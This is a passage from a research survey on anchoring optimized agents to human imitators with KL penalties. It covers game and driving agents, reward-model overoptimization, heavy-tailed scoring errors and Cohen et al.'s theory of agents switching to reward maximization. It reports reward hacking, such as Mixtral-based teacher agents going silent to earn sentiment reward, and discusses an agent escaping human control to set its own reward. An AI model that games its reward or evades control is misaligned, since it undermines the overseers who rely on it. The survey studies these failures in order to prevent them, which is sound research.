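One possible reason that removing the penalty lowers the score is that the estimated values contain errors, which a maximizer exploits. Another is that the simulation applies the same λ to every player, so at λ = 0 the agent plans for six maximizing opponents but actually plays against six imitators. In a mixed pool that included other search programs, the agent with λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9%, against 31.3% for a similar program without a penalty. This lead is narrower than the one against imitators, as we would expect if much of the original advantage came from predicting the imitators correctly.

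Besides the penalty, a limit on the available orders kept these agents close to human play. Even at λ = 0, the program chose from at most 30 sets of orders per turn, all drawn from those the imitator rated most likely. The results therefore can't show what a maximizer would do if it could choose any legal orders.

### Diplomacy against people

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) later tested this approach against human opponents in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*. They trained an agent called Diplodocus through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the imitator's choices. In its simulations, each player draws a λ from a range of values, so the agent prepares both for people who follow habit and for people who calculate. It chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001, a nominal weight of 10,000, except on the first turn,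 when it uses 0.01 so that its openings vary more, as human openings do.

Bakhtin and colleagues ran a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had six people and one agent, and the people knew that an agent was playing but not which player it was. Two versions of Diplodocus had average scores of 27% and 26%, the highest of any player with more than two games. They ranked first and third on a rating that adjusts for opponents and starting positions. The standard errors were about 4 points, and the researchers say the results don't prove that Diplodocus is better than the best people.

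Two other agents in the tournament help explain the result. One, trained by self-play without human data, averaged 13% and ranked 32nd of 43. The other, which maximized its score on the assumption that everyone else would behave like the imitator, averaged 23% and ranked sixth, too close to Diplodocus for the tournament to show which was stronger. The gap was clearer in a separate test against a pool of other programs, where that agent scored 18% and Diplodocus scored 28% to 29%.

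An agent that starts as an imitator can still move away from human play as it trains. One that trained without a penalty for doing so became steadily worse at predicting human moves. A version of Diplodocus trained with larger values of λ, the weight on that penalty, kept most of its accuracy while becoming much stronger.

Three expert players reviewed games without knowing which agent had played them. All three named a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the most human-like, but they disagreed about which version. One called the version trained with a wider range of λ "exceptional", and another called it "very weak".

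Diplodocus is good evidence that an anchor helps an agent model people. It is weaker evidence for keeping the agent's own weight moderate, because Diplodocus modelled other players with a range of weights but chose its own moves with a very high one.

### Driving among recorded drivers

A driver has to coordinate with strangers, so a driving style that works only with copies of oneself is dangerous. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained agents in a simulator built from recordings of real traffic. Copies of the same agent drove every car in a scene. Each copy's only reward was one point for reaching its destination, and a penalty kept its behavior close to that of an imitator trained on 30 minutes of human driving. The table gives results on the 200 scenes used in training.

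| | Imitator | Anchored agent | Agent without an anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached destination, among copies of itself | 50.2% | 93.4% | 93.4% |
| Collided, among copies of itself | 14.0% | 3.0% | 4.0% |
| Collided, among recorded drivers | 12.0% | 10.1% | 24.2% |
| Average departure from the human path (lower is closer) | 0.31 | 0.54 | 1.32 |

The anchor made the most difference when the other cars replayed what human drivers had done. On 10,000 new scenes with these recorded drivers, the anchored agent collided 14.7% of the time, about as often as the imitator (14.4%) and much less than the unanchored agent (27.3%). It also reached its destination 76% of the time, compared with 44% for the imitator. The anchor's small advantage when agents drove among copies of themselves may be noise, because in ten repeat runs on fewer scenes the anchored agents collided more often on average than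 the unanchored ones (5.0% against 3.3%).

Cornelisse and Vinitsky tried nine values of the anchoring weight λ, from 0.001 to 0.2, and found that 0.06 worked best overall. Stronger anchoring to the imitator made agents leave the road more often because they copied more of its mistakes.

In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) repeated the idea with about 63 years of simulated driving and a reward that also subtracted a point for colliding or leaving the road. They tested the agents among recorded drivers in 10,000 new scenes. They counted a collision as the agent's fault if the agent was moving toward a vehicle in front of it.

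| Agent | Human data | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play without an anchor | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Anchored self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| SMART (an imitator) | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

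With 30 minutes to 3 hours of human data, the anchored agent caused far fewer collisions than either alternative. Its crashes were also less severe. Only 2% of its at-fault collisions, or roughly one crash, changed its speed by more than 15 miles per hour, a level at which serious injury becomes much more likely, compared with about 23% for the unanchored agent.

Driving among copies of itself, the imitator trained on 30 minutes of data finished 28% of scenes without a mishap, while the agent anchored to it finished 97%. The agent apparently learned by trial and error to avoid most of the imitator's mistakes while keeping some of its style.

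The safety gain looks smaller when all failures count. Anchored agents left the road about twice as often as the unanchored one. With 30 minutes of data, collisions of every kind plus departures from the road total 3.4%, against 3.3% without an anchor. The lead over the imitator, SMART, also shrinks in difficult traffic. In the 200 scenes where drivers' paths crossed most, the best anchored agents caused collisions 2.1% to 2.8% of the time, compared with 2.7% for SMART and 4.9% for the unanchored agent.

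SMART was also the most human-like on a standard measure of realism, scoring 0.755 against 0.725 for the anchored agent and 0.680 for the unanchored one. So in driving, unlike in chess, the middle setting improved performance but made the agent somewhat less human-like.

Both driving studies use forward KL, as tree search does, rather than an exponential tilt. Their λ therefore does not translate into a guidance weight of 1/λ, and the ceiling on rare acts doesn't apply to their agents. Jacob and colleagues report that the direction of the penalty made no critical difference in their work, but they measured playing strength and prediction. The 2026 study used a single value of λ, 0.075. It shows that an anchor helps, but only the 2024 study looked for the best anchor strength.

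### Good scores in small worlds

All these agents were guided by scores that closely matched what people wanted. In chess, for example, a program that wins more games is a better program. None of the tests included a scorer that badly overrated some rare kind of behaviour, so they provide little evidence about whether a moderate weight protects against errors in the proxy reward.

The driving reward left out parts of good driving, and the anchor supplied some of them. Without the anchor, agents rushed to their destinations in 38 time steps on average and squeezed through narrow gaps. Anchored agents took 64 steps, kept more distance and gave way at junctions. This gives some support to the view that a reward need not describe everything about good behaviour. But Cornelisse and Vinitsky say it is unclear whether a penalty can in general make up for missing parts of a reward.

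The test environments were also small. A chess program can only play legal moves, and the driving scenes lasted nine seconds. The recorded drivers never reacted to the agent, so the test could not detect some trouble an agent might cause, such as making another driver swerve. Cornelisse and colleagues also ran a test with simple simulated drivers who keep their distance from the car ahead, but neither study tested its agents on the road with people.

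Like KL divergence, prediction accuracy is an average, so it can hide rare acts, including some that the imitator would occasionally commit. If a chess program made one bizarre move in every thousand, its prediction accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, about the same as the standard error. The driving test is more sensitive because it counts crashes directly, but 10,000 scenes of nine seconds add up to only 25 hours. Even if an agent had finished them all without a serious crash, its true rate of serious crashes could still be as high as 3 in 10,000 scenes, or about one every eight hours.

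## Whether true performance peaks at a middle weight that can be found in advance

A chatbot's score is usually a reward model's prediction of what people will prefer. Training raises this predicted score (the proxy reward), but people want answers that are actually good (the true reward). The case for a middle weight is strongest if true reward rises with the weight, peaks and then falls. Even then, a developer has to find the peak before going far past it.

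### The first measurements

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports the founding experiment. Human ratings would have cost too much, so the team used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. This model also labelled 100,000 pairs of replies. The team used most of those labels to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked both the proxy score and the true reward.

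They optimized in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by best-of-n, which draws n replies and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. Under both, true reward rose and then fell as the model moved away from its starting point. Researchers call the falling stage overoptimization. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gain in true reward R followed these curves:

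best-of-n: R = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: R = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b differ between the two methods, and most also depend on the proxy. The peak is where the slope is zero, at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning.

The team chose the form of the best-of-n curve after seeing results for n up to 1,000, or about 6 nats, and the curve then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The peak is harder to locate from early measurements with the reinforcement learning formula, because its position depends heavily on the ratio a/b. The peak comes at 7.4 nats if a/b is 2, but at 20 nats if a/b is 2.5.

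Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty, so their nominal weight was infinite and the middle setting was a time to stop training. When Gao and colleagues added penalties of different sizes, true reward still depended only on how far the model had moved. A penalty made the model settle at a shorter distance, as stopping early would have done. At any given distance, it raised the proxy reward but did not measurably improve the true reward. They warn that this result may be sensitive to other training settings.

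Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same gain. At equal proxy reward, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. A KL divergence that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

### What later experiments changed

True performance can rise and then fall even without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports consistent overoptimization in three methods that learn directly from pairs of better and worse answers, using models with 1 to 6.9 billion parameters.

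The effect of the tuned model's size is less settled. Gao and colleagues found that models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) cites a finding of this kind to support its choice of model. But *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports an exception when the proxy was a language model acting as a judge. Larger tuned models did better when the judge gave only a verdict, but they peaked earlier in training when it reasoned first. A larger judge did not always help. With a 4-billion-parameter tuned model, the peak rating was 1507 with an 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge and 1451 with a 14-billion-parameter one.

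Gao and colleagues found that more training data for the proxy improved true reward, but they had no clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple selection problem. The best of N normally distributed options lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. A set of M comparisons involves at most 2M outputs and carries no information about any others. If a share p of those outputs could answer the prompt at hand, and the policy is K nats from its base, the gain in true reward is at most

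σ · √(2 · min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of the true reward. Once K passes roughly log(pM), moving further gains nothing that the data can support.

Collecting more data therefore raises the justified weight only slowly. If proxy scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, a distance of K nats corresponds to a weight of √(2K). With p = 1, a thousand comparisons justify a distance of about 6.9 nats and a weight of 3.7, while a million justify about 13.8 nats and a weight of 5.3.

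To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter true reward model and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Under both best-of-n and exponential tilting, the height of the peak followed the square root of log M, with fits that explained 95% to 99% of the variation. For the smallest proxies, a plain log M fit about as well. The fits cover the peak's height, not its location, so the advice about how far to move rests mainly on the theory. That advice also depends on p, which nobody knows for a real set of prompts.

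The theory predicts that expected true reward levels off under harder optimization rather than falling. In the proof, the proxy is the best possible estimate of true reward given the comparisons, and optimizing such an estimate harder never lowers the expected true reward. This agrees with the earlier argument that an agent with well-calibrated beliefs should simply maximize. The fall in the experiments must therefore come from proxies that are worse than their data would allow.

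### One turning point or several

For an exact tilt, there is a simple test of whether a slightly higher weight would help. Let t(x) be the true reward and r(x) the proxy reward. As w rises, the average true reward changes at the rate

Cov_w(t, r)

which is the covariance of the two rewards over the tilted policy's outputs. A higher weight moves probability toward outputs with higher proxy scores, which is an improvement only if those outputs also tend to be better. At a peak, the covariance is zero.

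*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) builds a tuning method on conditions like this one. The method first replaces each proxy score with its rank among the imitator's outputs, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. This removes the arbitrary units that make raw weights hard to compare. It also bounds the score, so an exact tilt with weight w makes no act more than exp(w) times as likely as it is under the imitator.

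Under these conditions, they prove that as the weight increases, true reward must rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall (which they call reward hacking), or fall and then rise (reward grokking). A middle weight is best only under reward hacking.

The theorem is stated for any bounded, non-negative true reward, which is too broad. That includes, for example, a true reward of 1 for outputs ranked between 0.5 and 0.8, 10 for the top 0.1%, and 0 for all others.

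| Weight on the rank | Average true reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.37 |
| 15 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.95 |

Here true reward rises, falls and rises again. The conclusion holds if true reward changes direction at most once as we move up the proxy's ranking. That is plausible for a scorer whose only serious mistakes are among its highest scores. A scorer with several unrelated blind spots could produce several peaks, and a search that stopped at the first peak might miss a better one.

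The tuning method, HedgeTune, draws outputs from the imitator, collects a proxy score and a true score for each, and solves for the setting where true reward stops rising. In a synthetic test with 60,000 responses to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues made the proxy wrong only about the top-scoring few percent. They tuned a soft version of best-of-n, which picks among the samples with odds that grow exponentially with their proxy rank. Once there were around 50 samples, this gave about 10% more true reward than always taking the top-ranked one, even when the proxy was wrong about only the top 5% of responses.

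They also trained small proxies on labels from a larger reward model, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong, and tested them on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each. The method found the peak when true reward rose and then fell, but the best weight was zero when the proxy conflicted with the true reward from the start.

The method needs true scores for a sample of outputs, because proxy reward rises with the weight in every case and so cannot show where true performance peaks. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting these scores from a model that takes too much compute to use for every reply. If that model shares the proxy's mistakes, the method will find the peak of that model's scores rather than the peak of true performance.

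### Errors with heavy tails

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) ask which kinds of scoring error a KL penalty can control. They treat the proxy reward as the true reward plus an error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of a value above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential as t grows, so extreme values are rare but not extremely rare.

They prove that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the imitator, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. Such a policy can be made by raising the probability of scores above a high threshold t to c/t. The average score then rises by at least about c, because a share c/t of the outputs now score more than t. The next table gives the KL divergence for a gain of about 10 points or more.

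| Threshold t | Probability of a score above t | KL if the base probability is 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL if the base probability is exp(−t) (light tail) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.1 nats | 9.7 nats |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 nats | 9.9 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 nats | 10.0 nats |

With the heavy tail, the policy in the last row gains 10 points while behaving like the imitator 99.999% of the time. If the true reward is light-tailed, its average can hardly have changed. With the light tail, the same construction puts the policy about 10 nats from the imitator, and even the closest policy with the same gain, an exponential tilt, is 7.6 nats away.

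For a heavy-tailed score, the constant Z is infinite at every positive guidance weight, so the tilted distribution doesn't exist and there is no middle setting to find. A real model writes texts of limited length, so its scores have a maximum and the tilted distribution exists. But if the largest errors are big enough, even a small weight can put most of the probability on the texts where they occur.

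The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think that training with an ordinary penalty is more likely to increase both the proxy reward and the KL divergence, in which case true reward may still improve. They also note that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents the problem.

### Why independent errors do not cause a fall

Kwa and colleagues prove a more encouraging result for light-tailed errors that are independent of the true reward. If the true reward is also light-tailed and has no upper limit, its average grows without limit as the KL penalty shrinks.

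The algebra of tilting explains why. Call the true reward t and the error e. The tilt multiplies an output's probability by

exp(w · (t + e)) = exp(w · t) · exp(w · e)

If e is independent of t, the second factor does not affect the distribution of t. True reward then has the same distribution as it would with a perfect scorer at the same weight, and raising the weight never lowers average true reward.

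Error in the scorer reduces the gain in true reward at a given distance from the imitator. Suppose true reward and error are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. At a distance of 2 nats, the weight is 1.4 and true reward has risen by 1.4. With a perfect scorer, the weight at that distance would be 2 and true reward would have risen by 2.

So if the proxy's error is independent and light-tailed, it gives no reason to prefer a middle weight. Gao and colleagues similarly concluded that noise of this kind would have made true reward rise more slowly in their experiment but never fall. They attribute the fall they observed mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy learned from. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping.

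Kwa and colleagues doubt that errors are independent in practice, and they suspect that dependence explains the fall that Gao and colleagues measured. An error can do damage even if it averages zero at every level of quality. In an example adapted from theirs, quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scorer is exact for outputs of quality above 1 or below −1, but on the mediocre outputs in between, its error has a standard deviation of 2. At high weights, nearly all the probability goes to mediocre outputs that the scorer badly overrates, so average quality can't get past 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but the tilt still favours the better of the mediocre outputs.)

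### Measuring the tails

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 random token sequences with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a chatbot. The scores on the chatbot's texts looked roughly normal, as did the smaller model's scores on random sequences. It was unclear whether the larger model's scores on random sequences had heavy tails.

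Random samples rarely reach the far end of a tail, so the team also searched for sequences that the larger model would score very highly. The best one scored about 2.2, while the chatbot's average was 0.3. However, the chatbot was astronomically unlikely to write that sequence. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would be 13 nats from the chatbot and would raise the average score by about 0.02. This is good evidence that these two models did not have the problem, although no search can cover every possible text.

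Clipping the reward bounds the score but can introduce its own error. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a trading agent with heavy-tailed profits. Clipping those profits would give the agent the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one.

Another option is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that a penalty based on Rényi divergence, a relative of KL divergence, keeps proxy reward bounded at a fixed distance for a broad class of tails. This penalty replaces the exponential tilt with a function of the score that grows more slowly. That limits how much extra probability an output can get from an extreme scoring error, but does not make the proxy more accurate.

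The tail of the score distribution also matters when scores are bounded. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) examines how many of the imitator's outputs score near the maximum. If very few do, a handful of extreme scores can largely determine which output is selected, and any of those scores may be wrong.

### Tempering the imitator as well as tilting it

The ordinary tilt takes the imitator's probabilities as they are. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang and colleagues add a second exponent, here called s, and sample from

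p(x)^s · exp(w · r(x)) / Z

At s = 1 this is the ordinary tilt. At s = 2 it squares the imitator's odds, which favours its most common outputs, and at s = 0 it replaces the imitator's probabilities with equal ones for all possible outputs. Changing s is the same as adding (s − 1) · log p(x) to the weighted reward.

In the science-question test described earlier, they fitted both exponents on 200 questions with known answers and tested them on 4,041 others. The imitator was right 63.4% of the time when it sampled its answers and 66.1% when it always gave its most likely answer, so sharpening it helped a little even without a scorer. As the artificial scorer became less accurate, the tuned mixture gave it less weight, and accuracy declined gradually instead of collapsing. When the scorer did worse than random guessing, the best weight was negative, because a high score was then evidence against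 an answer. With s fixed at 1 and negative weights excluded, the procedure is essentially HedgeTune.

In a second experiment, one of four small language models wrote candidate answers to school mathematics problems, and all four judged them. Each judge's score for an answer was the average log-probability it assigned to the answer's tokens. The team fitted the judges' weights on 200 problems and tested them on 1,119 others. The table shows the percentage of problems solved, averaged over pools of 20 to 200 candidates.

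| Model that wrote the answers | One sampled answer | Best untuned best-of-n | Tuned weights, sampled answer | Tuned weights, top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | 43.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2 | 44.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3 | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5 | 81.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 |

Tuning helped with the three weaker models and made no clear difference with the strongest. Taking the top answer beat sampling in every row. Once the team had balanced the judges against one another, the largest possible overall weight worked best. This makes sense when each problem has one right answer and variety has no value, but these results do not support a middle weight.

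The best weights also changed with the model that wrote the answers. The best weight for Phi-3.5's judgments was about 34 when Gemma-3 wrote the answers, 35 when Qwen2 did, and 17 when Qwen3 did.

Tempering can strengthen or remove the imitator's protection. Suppose the imitator nearly always gives one normal reply, but gives a flawed reply once in a million times. At s = 2, the weight must be twice as large as at s = 1 before the scorer's mistake makes the flawed reply as common as the normal one. At s = 0, the imitator's probabilities have no effect. For accurate scorers, the fitted s in the science test was close to 0. That is harmless when the only possible outputs are five letters, but in open-ended writing it would remove the imitator's limit on how common rare acts can become. A set of 200 labelled questions would be very unlikely to reveal the danger.

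### What it takes to find the peak beforehand

A developer can estimate how true performance changes with the weight without running the tilted model. People rate a sample of the imitator's outputs, and the developer reweights each rating by exp(w · r(x)) to predict the average at weight w. The sample has to grow roughly exponentially with the tilted policy's distance from the imitator. A modest sample is enough at 2 nats, but 10 nats requires tens of thousands of outputs for each prompt.

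Rare flaws are harder to catch. In the earlier example, a one-in-a-million flaw with a 10-point scoring advantage took over at a weight of about 1.4. A sample of 12,600 responses to that prompt has almost a 99% chance of missing it. The estimated curve would then not show the fall, so the developer also needs to collect ratings of the tilted model's own outputs while raising the weight in small steps.

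Training signals are a poor substitute for ratings. *EvalStop* (2026) compares rules for ending training runs on a shared computing platform. A rule based only on training loss caught 38% of the runs that exploited their reward but also stopped 25% of the healthy ones, because the loss levels off at a similar stage in both. Stopping runs at a fixed stage cut short about two thirds of the healthy ones. A rule that used an outside evaluation stopped only 1.5% of healthy runs, and 98% of the runs it stopped were bad.

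A developer could instead rely on a known limit to the proxy's error. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats rewards as vectors and assumes a limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. Training can then stop before any reward within that angle of the proxy would start to fall. This rule provably avoids overoptimization, but it may stop training too early if the true reward would have kept rising. The developer also has to know the limit on the angle, which again requires some information about the true reward.

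The best weight for one system may not be the best for another. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found that different language models did best with different reward models. A more accurate reward model could produce worse results within a fixed amount of training if it gave a model's outputs nearly equal scores. In a tilt, such a reward model would need a higher weight to have much effect.

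The peak can also move when the model, the scorer and the customers all stay the same. Suppose that in the customer-service example a careful fix has a true value of 1, an apology has a true value of 0, and the harm done by a false promise varies.

| Harm of a false promise, measured in careful fixes | Best weight |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 0.7 |
| 12 or more | 0 |

A company that ignores the harm to its customers would choose a weight of 2.1, at which 18% of replies are false promises. A regulator who thinks one false promise outweighs a dozen careful fixes would not allow any tilting with this scorer. More data about the replies would not settle their disagreement, because they weigh the harm of false promises differently.

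## Whether the imitator rules out what people would never do

A moderate weight keeps a terrible act rare only if the imitator almost never commits it. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that even a careful imitator can't rule out acts that people never commit, and that a strong enough optimizer will exploit whatever the imitator doesn't rule out.

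### A coin that never lands heads

KL divergence depends on direction, and imitation training controls the wrong direction for ruling out what a person would never do. Cohen and colleagues show this with a coin. Suppose a trusted person never chooses heads, and an imitator chooses heads one time in a thousand. Training rewards the imitator for giving high probability to what the person did, which keeps KL(person‖imitator) small. In this example it is −log(0.999), or about 0.001 nats. A tuned policy that also chooses heads one time in a thousand has zero divergence from the imitator, but KL(policy‖person) is infinite because the policy sometimes chooses heads and the person never does.

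Ordinary distances obey the triangle inequality. If two towns are each within a mile of a third, they are within two miles of each other. KL divergence does not obey this rule, so even if the imitator is close to people and the tuned policy is close to the imitator, there is no limit on how far the tuned policy can be from people.

An imitator that chooses heads one time in a thousand may be harmless. But a policy that always chooses heads is only log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from that imitator, so a trainer who penalizes departures from the imitator imposes only a modest penalty on something that should have been impossible.

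### What a careful imitator must leave open

A real imitator might learn to make heads extremely rare if it saw enough tosses. The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns new situations, where past data help less. It assumes an idealized imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, a prediction method Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. The imitator considers every program that could be producing the person's actions and gives a program of n bits a starting weight of 2^(−n). It updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it watches the person, and predicts with the weighted average of all the programs. No computer can do this exactly, but it is a standard model of very careful and open-minded reasoning.

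For any program that predicts people well, we can write a twin that copies it until some event E first happens, then searches for a policy with a near-maximal score and follows that policy. The twin needs extra code to recognize E, compute the score, decide how high a score is enough, and run the search. If this code adds Δ bits, the twin's starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.

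Until E happens, the twin and the original make identical predictions, so no amount of data can favour one over the other. When E does happen, the twins together still hold at least a share 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. For any sequence of actions x, therefore,

imitator(x) ≥ 2^(−Δ) · maximizer(x)

where maximizer(x) is the probability of x under the score-seeking policy. Rearranging and taking logarithms gives

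KL(maximizer‖imitator) ≤ Δ · log 2

or 0.69 nats per bit. (The published theorem divides by log 2 instead of multiplying by it, which makes the bound looser but still true.) This limit covers the whole of the agent's remaining life, however long that is.

Most of the extra code is short, including the instructions to add up the rewards and run a basic search. The exception is the target score, because the search in the proof uses the target multiplied by the probability that the idealized model gave to the entire history so far. Cohen and colleagues admit that this term is harder to understand. If the product is rounded to a power of two, the code only has to specify the exponent, though the score achieved may then be only half of the best possible. For a history that contains a billion bits of information, the exponent takes up to about 40 bits, or 28 nats. The length of the code needed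 to switch to maximization is therefore not strictly fixed, but it grows only about as fast as the logarithm of the history's length.

Whether a tilted agent switches depends on how much it gains by switching. The table is based on the assumptions that the imitator gives the switch the lowest probability the proof allows and that the agent's other options all earn the same score.

| Extra code, Δ | Imitator's probability of switching | Cost of switching | Weight for an even chance, if switching gains 1 point | Weight for an even chance, if it gains 100 points |
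|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 nats | 6.9 | 0.07 |
| 30 bits | 1 in 1.1 billion | 20.8 nats | 20.8 | 0.21 |
| 100 bits | 1 in 10^30 | 69.3 nats | 69.3 | 0.69 |

The ceiling on rare acts still holds in this case. If the agent's total reward lies between 0 and 1 and Δ is 30 bits, the probability of switching is about 1 in 7 million at a weight of 5. The ceiling weakens when rewards add up over a long life, because Δ stays about the same while the gain from switching keeps growing. An agent that gains 0.01 points per step by switching gains 100 points in 10,000 steps, and a weight of only 0.21 then gives it an even chance of switching.

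Cohen and colleagues worry most about agents for which near-maximal reward is itself a sign of disaster. They imagine an agent that could secure the highest reward forever by escaping human control and setting its own reward. If only unsafe strategies of this kind achieve near-maximal reward, and the agent can find them, then a penalty loose enough to allow that reward also allows the disaster, even though nobody in the training data would have done such a thing.

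### Why more data helps so slowly

More training data does not weaken the twins, because they match the originals on everything that has happened so far. It helps only because simple events are no longer new, so the agent has to wait for one that takes longer to describe before it switches. Each extra bit of description adds only 0.69 nats to the divergence that switching causes. The agent can copy the imitator while it waits, which adds no divergence.

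Cohen and colleagues prove that, as time passes, the description length of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, such as the logarithm of the logarithm of the time elapsed. Their proof uses events of the form "this is step number T". Each happens exactly once, and some enormous numbers have very short descriptions, so there is always a simple event of this form still to come.

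That proof is less worrying for an agent that runs for a limited time, because the next step with a very short description may be a trillion steps away, long after the developer has switched the agent off. But new situations also arise for other reasons. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, whose developers keep running into road conditions that nobody has recorded, despite having enormous datasets.

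Limiting total variation distance instead of KL divergence would not help. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. If a trainer allows a distance of 0.01, the best policy moves 1% of its probability to the highest-scoring action, even if the imitator gives that action no probability at all. A finite KL divergence would at least rule out such an action. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, only optimal actions become more likely, even when the imitator copies people perfectly.

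### A teacher who says nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral, an openly available language model. Their agent played a teacher talking with a student. Untuned Mixtral wrote the student's lines and was also the agent's anchor policy. After each student reply, another model rated how positive the reply sounded on a scale from 0 to 1, and that rating was the agent's reward. Conversations ended after 256 tokens. Instead of setting a guidance weight, the team capped the agent's total KL divergence from Mixtral over a whole conversation, at 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

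With 20 nats, the agents playing the teacher learned to say nothing instead of encouraging the student, and the student then said nothing back. An empty reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and silent exchanges use so few tokens that many neutral replies can earn more than a few cheerful ones. The agents also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, the agents moved toward silence too, but could not ensure that every reply was empty.

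Most of the divergence came in the first few replies. Once a conversation contains several silent exchanges, Mixtral predicts more silence, so the agent can stay silent with almost no further divergence. In the theorem too, starting a simple behaviour adds a lot of divergence, and continuing it adds very little.

The team used GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, to compare pairs of conversations. It rated untuned Mixtral's teaching better than the 10-nat agents' in 84.7% of comparisons and better than the 20-nat agents' in 88.7%. It rated the 10-nat agents better than the 20-nat agents in 82.3% of comparisons. It also rated untuned Mixtral as more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat agents in 96% of comparisons.

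The team then doubled the conversations to 512 tokens without changing the total divergence allowed, which halved the divergence available per token. Empty replies were about as common as before with 10 nats and more common with 20, even though less divergence per token might have made the agents look more like Mixtral. This happened because a longer conversation leaves more room for empty replies after the switch.

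An agent within 10 nats of Mixtral can always do something that Mixtral does in only one conversation out of 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly answers a student with silence. They infer that their agents were within 10 nats of Mixtral but further than that from people. This is plausible, but it rests on a guess about Mixtral's training data rather than a count.

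The experiment also does not test the most alarming parts of the theory. Staying silent was simple and probably close to optimal for this reward, but its optimality was not what made it simple, so the runs do not test whether near-optimal policies generally have short descriptions. No agent waited for an unprecedented event before changing its behaviour, and the worst outcome was that the teacher was rude. The runs also allowed total divergences of 10 and 20 nats, well above the earlier limit of 3.1 nats for an exact tilt at a weight of 5 with a total reward between 0 and 1. But the teacher's reward could add up to many points in one conversation, so a modest weight might have allowed just as much divergence.

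One reply in the forum thread *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* suggests that the penalty keeps sentences natural but hardly restrains long-term plans, so a model could write elegant paragraphs that lead to cheating. A commenter in a LessWrong discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* wondered whether trainers should also check that a high-level summary of the output looks normal. A summary of the silent lesson would look odd, but the commenter noted that someone would have to test whether the check works more generally.

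### Why imitation alone may still be safe

Cohen and Hutter, two of the same researchers, defend plain imitation in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They point out that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely poor imitation of a person. Since training pushes an advanced imitator to be indistinguishable from people, anyone who predicts such an outcome needs a very careful argument.

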